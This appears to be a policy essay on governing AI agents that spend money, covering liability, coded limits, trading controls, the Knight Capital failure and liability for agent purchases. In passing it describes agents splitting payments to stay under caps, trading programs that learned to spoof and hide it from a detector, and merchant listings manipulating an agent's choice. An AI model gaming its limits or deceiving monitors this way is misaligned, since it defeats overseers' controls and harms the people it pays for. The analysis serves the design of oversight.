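Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asked when the law should require precautions in advance and when it should let injured people sue. Liability has the advantage when the party creating a risk understands it better than a regulator does, since that party can choose its own precautions. It is also usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when the responsible party couldn't pay for the harm or would probably never be sued.

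Suppose a precaution costs a firm $1,000 a year and removes a 10% annual chance that its agent causes $50,000 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5,000 a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if the firm owns only $10,000, and its victims would manage to sue half the time, its expected liability is 0.1 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $500, so the firm saves money by skipping the precaution.

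Agents make both problems more likely. A small firm can run an agent that handles far more money than the firm owns, and someone the agent harms may know only a blockchain address. On the other hand, no regulator knows whether $2,000 is a sensible cap for a particular company's purchases.

When the company sets the cap for its own agent, the rule is written by the party with the relevant knowledge, so Shavell's concern about regulators' ignorance mostly doesn't apply. His concern about weak incentives still applies to harm to others. The company has a strong reason to limit its own losses, but less reason to pay for a check that mainly protects strangers, such as the sanctions rule. Outside pressure matters most for limits of that kind.

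### Precise rules and broad standards

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) examines a related choice between rules, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers writing a rule decide what counts as too fast before anyone drives, while a court applying a standard decides afterwards, case by case. Rules cost more to write but less to apply, so they suit conduct that happens often.

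The same comparison works for a coded limit. Let *F* be the cost of writing and testing the code, *r* the cost of each automatic check, and *s* the cost of having a person judge one payment. The code is cheaper once the number of payments exceeds

n = F / (s − r).

If the code costs $4,000, each check costs $0.10, and each human judgment costs $5.10, the break-even point is 800 payments. An agent that makes five payments a week would reach it in about three years, while one that makes 100 a day would take eight days.

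Kaplow also argued that a rule need not be crude, because lawmakers can add as many exceptions as they are willing to work out in advance. The company could do the same, but it would have to anticipate each exception, and each one adds code that can fail. A standard lets the judge consider facts that nobody expected. "Treat the suppliers fairly" may therefore work better as a standard that a person applies to a sample of the agent's decisions every quarter.

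Coded limits look strongest when an agent takes many similar actions, the system enforcing the limits has access to the relevant facts, and mistakes are hard to reverse. Securities trading meets all three conditions, and its regulators already require automatic limits.

### Limits on orders before they reach the market

Some brokers give customers' software direct access to stock exchanges, and a faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, to control this risk. Brokers with market access must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these limits itself. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply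 with the rule.

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 contains more detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. These firms must use price collars, which reject orders priced too far from a reference price, and must cap each order's value and volume and the number of messages sent. Another control disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. A firm may override a control to place a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk staff have verified the order.

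The regulation also requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The function can't undo completed trades, and neither can the stop mechanism that the Data Act requires for some smart contracts.

The supplier wallet has similar limits on each action and on the total, and it also prevents the party they bind from controlling them. The securities rules add a check for duplicates, which the wallet lacks, and require a yearly review of the controls. They let each firm set most of its own limits, so regulators don't need to know how much every firm should trade.

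### Knight Capital

The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains how Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes while subject to the Market Access Rule.

In July 2012, Knight began installing new software on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the servers, and nobody checked the work.

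When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the exchanges had filled them. While handling 212 small customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own.

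| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with the customer orders behind them | None |
| A limit on the firm's total exposure that could block orders | A $2 million limit on the account that collected the trades, with no automatic link to the firm's total exposure |
| Automatic warnings about large positions | A monitoring tool that relied on people to watch it |
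| Review of newly installed code | No written requirement for a second technician to check |
| Instructions for an emergency | No adequate guidance for staff |

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, employees made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which caused those servers to activate Power Peg too.

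Knight's $2 million limit resembles a spending cap in an agent's prompt, because it set a boundary but didn't enforce it. For an agent, the equivalent of the comparison missing from the router is a check of payments against invoices. If the purchasing agent has received invoices for $5,000 this week, it shouldn't pay more than that, even though its weekly cap is $10,000.

Fourteen months after the failure, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of its trading losses. A legal duty to have controls hadn't ensured that Knight's controls worked. The losses were a much larger penalty than the fine, but they nearly destroyed the firm, which needed a rescue from investors within days.

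In a later case, controls partly worked. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in 2024, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. The firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss a pop-up with hundreds of warnings without scrolling through them all.

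Neither case shows how often pre-trade limits prevent losses, because orders that a control rejects rarely make the news. But the cases suggest testing whether each of an agent's limits can block an action and whether anyone can override it.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main logging and oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) sets out how these duties apply to agents in finance. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the systems effectively and stop them, with stronger oversight for more autonomous systems.

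These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on that list, so the purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk. It could be if the company also used it to decide which sole traders deserved credit.

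A smart contract would satisfy only part of these duties. An officer can stop an agent's payments by pausing its wallet, but a credit-scoring agent could keep rejecting applicants while its wallet was frozen. A stop button also doesn't provide effective oversight if the person in charge of it can't tell when something is wrong.

### Guidance for US brokers and banks

In December 2025, FINRA (2025), which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on trends in generative AI to its annual oversight report. FINRA lists risks from agents, including acting without human approval, exceeding the user's intended authority, and taking so many steps that outcomes become hard to trace. It also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors.

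According to the law firm Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the monitoring that FINRA describes includes logs of prompts and outputs, and a record of which model version a firm used and when. The version matters because, as Han's tests showed, a new release can make an old decision impossible to reproduce.

In its report, FINRA says firms "may want to consider" limits on agents' behaviour, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Guda and colleagues overstate this when they call such limits a "required supervisory consideration". The binding requirement is the older duty to supervise the firm's business, and firms remain responsible for decisions that generative AI influences.

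US banking guidance on models excludes AI agents. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which had shaped how banks test and approve statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change to the banks it supervises. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it.

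The guidance doesn't count simple arithmetic, or most software that follows fixed rules, as a model. If a bank ran the supplier wallet, the guidance would therefore cover neither the agent nor the spending caps. The bank's general duties to manage risk would still apply.

Regulators have since begun to fill this gap. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (October 2026) reported that the three agencies were asking banks what limits they set on their agents, whether they could audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut an agent down.

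On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components. They cover restrictions on what a system can do, human approval for consequential decisions, and records good enough to reconstruct significant actions. They also cover procedures to suspend a system and reverse harmful actions, though a payment on a public blockchain would be difficult to reverse.

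This framework creates no new requirements either. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the framework's language largely permissive and notes that the OCC expects to keep updating it. The third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), has asked for comments on how it should examine banks' technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the agencies to undo recent changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers.

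At the end of 2026, US financial regulators broadly agree on the controls they want around agents but have made few of them mandatory. A bank could adopt all these controls with software on its own servers, without a smart contract.

### Payment, sanctions and money-laundering law

Older laws may bind the agent's owner more tightly than any guidance on AI. US sanctions law allows civil penalties even when the payer didn't know that the recipient was sanctioned, so the company can't escape liability by blaming its agent or an oracle that updated late. But the Treasury's sanctions office treats an effective compliance programme as a reason to reduce a penalty, so a record of when the company screened each supplier could lower the penalty even if the screening failed.

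Anti-money-laundering duties fall mainly on banks, exchanges and other payment firms, which must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. EU rules also require crypto firms to send the names of the payer and recipient with a transfer. If the company pays directly from its own wallet to a supplier's wallet, no such firm is involved, and the checks happen when the company or the supplier exchanges stablecoins for ordinary money.

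An agent can attract suspicion without breaking any limit. Criminals sometimes split payments to stay below reporting thresholds, and monitoring software checks for that pattern. An agent that regularly split $3,000 bills into two $1,500 payments to stay under its cap would produce a similar pattern.

The EU's Payment Services Directive requires payers to approve a specific amount and recipient for most online payments, using two kinds of evidence, such as a phone and a fingerprint. A mandate signed in advance for "at most $2,000" to any of three suppliers doesn't clearly meet this requirement, so payment companies have to rely on an exemption or ask the user to confirm the final order.

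### Supervision built into the ledger

Regulators could also check compliance by reading the blockchain. Auer (2019) proposed this for markets in tokenised assets in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) working paper *Embedded supervision*. Today, a bank collects data, calculates whether it holds enough capital and reports the result. If its assets and debts were tokens on a ledger, the supervisor could do the calculation from the ledger. The bank would have less to report, which would especially help small firms because reporting costs them more relative to their size.

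The supervisor would have to be confident that nobody would rewrite the ledger. Under Auer's test, a transaction is final once reversing it would cost more than anyone could gain, including by hiding something from the supervisor. If a firm could avoid a $5 million penalty by bribing the parties that maintain the ledger, the bribe would have to cost more than $5 million for the transaction to be final.

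Auer also stressed that such a system needs ordinary law and institutions behind it. A ledger can show that a firm owns a token for a house, but a court has to treat the token's owner as the owner of the house. Embedded supervision, like any log, covers only what somebody recorded. It detects violations but doesn't block them. A supervisor reading the supplier wallet's payments would notice an unlawful one sooner than an annual auditor, but still after it had settled.

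Project Mandala moved the compliance check ahead of the payment. The BIS Innovation Hub ran the project with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore, and announced in October 2024 that they had completed a proof of concept. A rules engine checks a proposed cross-border payment against the relevant countries' requirements, including sanctions screening and controls on capital flows. A proof engine then produces evidence of compliance that accompanies the payment. The partners tested the design on lending between Singapore and Malaysia and on investment between South Korea and Australia.

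This resembles the certificates of validity described earlier, except that central banks help to define the policies, which reduces the chance that a company has misread the law. But if a country encoded a rule wrongly, every bank using the engine would repeat the mistake. A proof of concept can't show how often that would happen.

### A hard stop in hospitals

Unlike these financial examples, health care has a randomised trial of a blocking rule. The blood thinner warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, tested an ordering system that almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing the two together. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres to work with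 or without the block.

Clinicians who met the block gave up the order in 57.2% of cases (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. The block was a clear success by the measure the researchers had chosen, but they stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

The trial didn't involve AI, and it counted changed orders instead of prevented bleeds. It is still useful because it measured both the benefit and the harm of a hard limit on real users, whereas Ghosh's tests of a wallet guard used scripted scenarios. The four delays resemble Szabo's example of the car on the freeway. A late payment is rarely as serious as a late antibiotic, so a company can usually tolerate more wrongly blocked actions than a hospital can. The company should still give the agent a quick way to reach someone who can pay from another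 account.

### Agents in a consumer-credit business

Guda and colleagues, of the consultancy VectorTech, also report on agents they helped deploy to check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Before the change, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. The rest went to human reviewers and took up to a week.

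Those figures leave out roughly one in nine applicants, who never reached the agents because the system required both a working phone number and an email address. Of 900 applicants, 100 would be unable to enter the system, 640 (about 71%) would get a same-day answer and 160 would go to a reviewer. The firm considered a separate route for the excluded applicants but decided it would cost too much.

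Good records were essential because US credit law requires a lender that turns someone down to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. At first, the system logged each use of a tool but not the case it belonged to, so an auditor couldn't trace a refusal back to the checks behind it. The developers had to change every tool to carry a case number. Access reviews also found that the agents had much broader permissions than their tasks required. Nobody had misused these permissions, but the auditors still counted them as a failure.

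From this experience, the consultants derived five conditions that every case should meet:

- every action carries the same case number;
- the agent uses only the tools allowed for its role;
- every decision relies on the current, approved policy;
- the model receives only selected fields, with personal details removed;
- an auditor can reconstruct the basis of the decision from the case number.

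The paper proves that an automatic check marks a case complete exactly when it meets all five conditions. A case that fails goes to a person before the decision takes effect. The proof assumes that most of the hard problems are already solved, namely that every tool and model call passes through the controls, that nobody can alter the log, and that the systems that classify data and policies are correct. The paper also acknowledges that a case can pass every check and still record the wrong decision.

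The deployment's most serious failure came from a control that required a person to approve each new policy before the agents could use it. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept applying the old policy while the new one awaited approval, so customers went through checks they no longer needed. Internal audit found the problem after the agents' monitoring missed it. The consultants suggest sending affected cases to a person while an update is pending. The failure is also a reason to have someone periodically compare the rules in force on the supplier wallet with the rules the company now wants.

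The people who did the work reported the results, and the client's records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the results. There is also no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the agents and how much from reorganising the process. The reported failures are more convincing than the successes because consultants have little reason to invent them.

The study also mentions the collective discrimination that separate checks can miss. Federal rules that took effect in July 2026 removed the "effects test" from the main regulation on fair lending. A gap in approval rates between groups may therefore no longer be enough to violate that federal law, although state laws can still apply. A bank that wants to prevent such gaps may have to set the limit itself.

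### A regulator made of agents

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose much closer supervision of AI in finance. They argue that the banks' practice of testing a model once and then reviewing it periodically doesn't suit systems that change and interact. Their alternative has four layers of software modules, some with fixed rules and some that are agents themselves. The first layer sits beside each model and can stop it within milliseconds. The second belongs to the firm and combines data from all its models. Regulators run the third, which looks for patterns across firms, and independent auditors run the fourth.

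Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders it doesn't intend to fill. In earlier simulations, one trading program whose only goal was profit learned to spoof, and another learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate trading until a detector eventually forced it to trade honestly. Kurshan and colleagues suggest using such a detector in the first layer. A firm-level version could find spoofing that several agents carry out together, and a regulator's version could find it across firms.

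Kurshan and colleagues state in their abstract that the case study "shows how the layered controls quarantine harmful behavior in real time". But the case study only describes where tools from the earlier simulations might fit. They built no layered system and measured nothing. They also claim that the design fits current model-risk rules, but they refer to the 2011 guidance, which US regulators have since withdrawn.

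Separate layers make sense for rules about totals and patterns, which no single enforcement point can check. The first layer is weaker than a smart contract in one respect, because its modules run in the same environment as the model, and a fault or an attack there could disable both. The third layer would let regulators send compulsory updates to every firm, so a faulty update could halt legitimate trading at all of them at once. The proposal recommends varied and redundant modules partly to limit failures of this kind, but every firm would still have to apply the same compulsory rule.

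### One mistaken payment, four ways

Suppose supplier B sends the company an invoice for $1,800. A bookkeeper pays it by bank transfer on Monday. On Wednesday, the purchasing agent finds the same invoice in its inbox and pays it again in stablecoins. Supplier B is approved, the amount is under $2,000, and the week's total is under $10,000.

Suppose an agent submits a payment for an invoice that the company has already paid by bank transfer. The contract has no access to the bank account, so it pays again. A manager asked to approve the payment would see a real invoice from a familiar supplier, and would stop it only if they remembered the transfer or looked it up. An auditor who compares the bank statement with the blockchain at the end of the month finds both payments, and the company then asks for its money back. The law generally requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it,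 but if the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company may get very little.

| | Prevents | Detects | Explains | Compensates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The payment, if the manager checks the bank account | The duplicate, on the same condition | Who approved it and what the screen showed | Nothing |
| Coded limit | Not this payment, but spending beyond $10,000 a week | Nothing, because the payment broke no rule | Which rules the payment satisfied | Nothing, unless the contract holds a deposit |
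| Audit | Not this payment, but perhaps the next one | The duplicate, about a month later | How the agent came to pay, if the log is complete | Nothing directly, but it supplies evidence for a claim |
| Liability | Only what people avoid for fear of paying | Nothing by itself | Whatever evidence the parties have to disclose | Up to $1,800, if supplier B can pay and the claim is worth pursuing |

The company could add a rule, modeled on the Market Access Rule's test for duplicates, that the wallet pays each invoice number only once. This would stop the agent from paying an invoice twice, but it would not account for the bookkeeper's payment unless the wallet also received the bank's records. The simplest fix may be to pay supplier B through only one route.

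How much to spend on approval depends on how often mistakes happen and how much of the money comes back. If one payment in 500 is a mistake, the expected loss on a $1,800 payment is $3.60. An approval that costs $5 of a manager's time isn't worth it, even if the manager catches every mistake. At that error rate, approval is worth its cost only for payments above $2,500. If honest suppliers return nine-tenths of the mistakenly paid money after the audit, the threshold rises to $25,000. A company that pays only known suppliers can therefore rely more on audit, while one whose agent pays strangers needs stricter limits and more approvals.

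### Whether authorisation should shift liability

Supplier B has no right to keep a second payment, so the duplicate is legally simple. Deciding who should bear the loss is harder when the agent buys the wrong thing and the seller delivers it. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes such purchases as "authorized, delivered, and wrong". In one example, an agent with a $5,000 holiday budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Wagman argues that existing ways to dispute a payment don't clearly settle who should pay for an agent's bad judgment.

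For now, people approve many of these purchases. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to confirm each one. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

One view is that the principal should bear the loss whenever the agent stayed within its signed limits. The principal chose the agent, gained from using it and could have set tighter limits. A seller that checked the mandate can't know what the buyer privately wanted, and it couldn't safely ship anything if buyers could cancel by blaming their software. US contract law already tends to support this view. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did.

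Bank transfers provide a precedent too. Under Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. A signed mandate could similarly help determine who bears the loss from an AI agent's payment.

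The opposing view is that a signature shows what the agent was allowed to do but little about why it acted. Louck and colleagues found that a merchant's listing could persuade an agent to choose a more expensive product while every signature remained valid. If the mandate put the whole loss on the buyer, that merchant would profit from the manipulation, and the developer of an easily misled model would have less reason to improve it. Buyers often can't tell which models resist such persuasion. Consumers would lose the most, because many of their legal protections cover "unauthorised" payments, and a bank could cite the mandate as proof that the buyer authorised the payment.

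Wagman suggests assigning each loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. Card networks did something similar when chip cards arrived. They made whichever party hadn't adopted the chip pay for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing agent payment standards will agree on such a rule by themselves, since each would prefer others to bear the loss.

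The party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost differs from case to case. When an agent books the wrong weekend, it may be the user who left out the dates or the developer whose model misread them. When a merchant manipulates the agent's choice, it is the merchant. When a $15,000 payment goes through under a $2,000 mandate, it is the wallet provider that failed to check the limit. A court can decide each case, but a dispute over $1,800 rarely justifies the cost of a lawsuit.

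Shavell argued that meeting a regulation shouldn't by itself excuse a party from liability, because nobody would then take more care than the regulation required. By the same reasoning, an agent's valid mandate could bind the principal to a sale by an honest seller, but the principal could still claim against a merchant that manipulated the agent, a provider that skipped a check, or a developer that hid a known defect.

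The claim against the provider would depend on whether its checks were reasonable, and reasonableness is a standard in Kaplow's sense. Once the same disputes had come up often enough, payment networks could replace that standard with a list of required checks, and a provider that omitted one would bear the loss.
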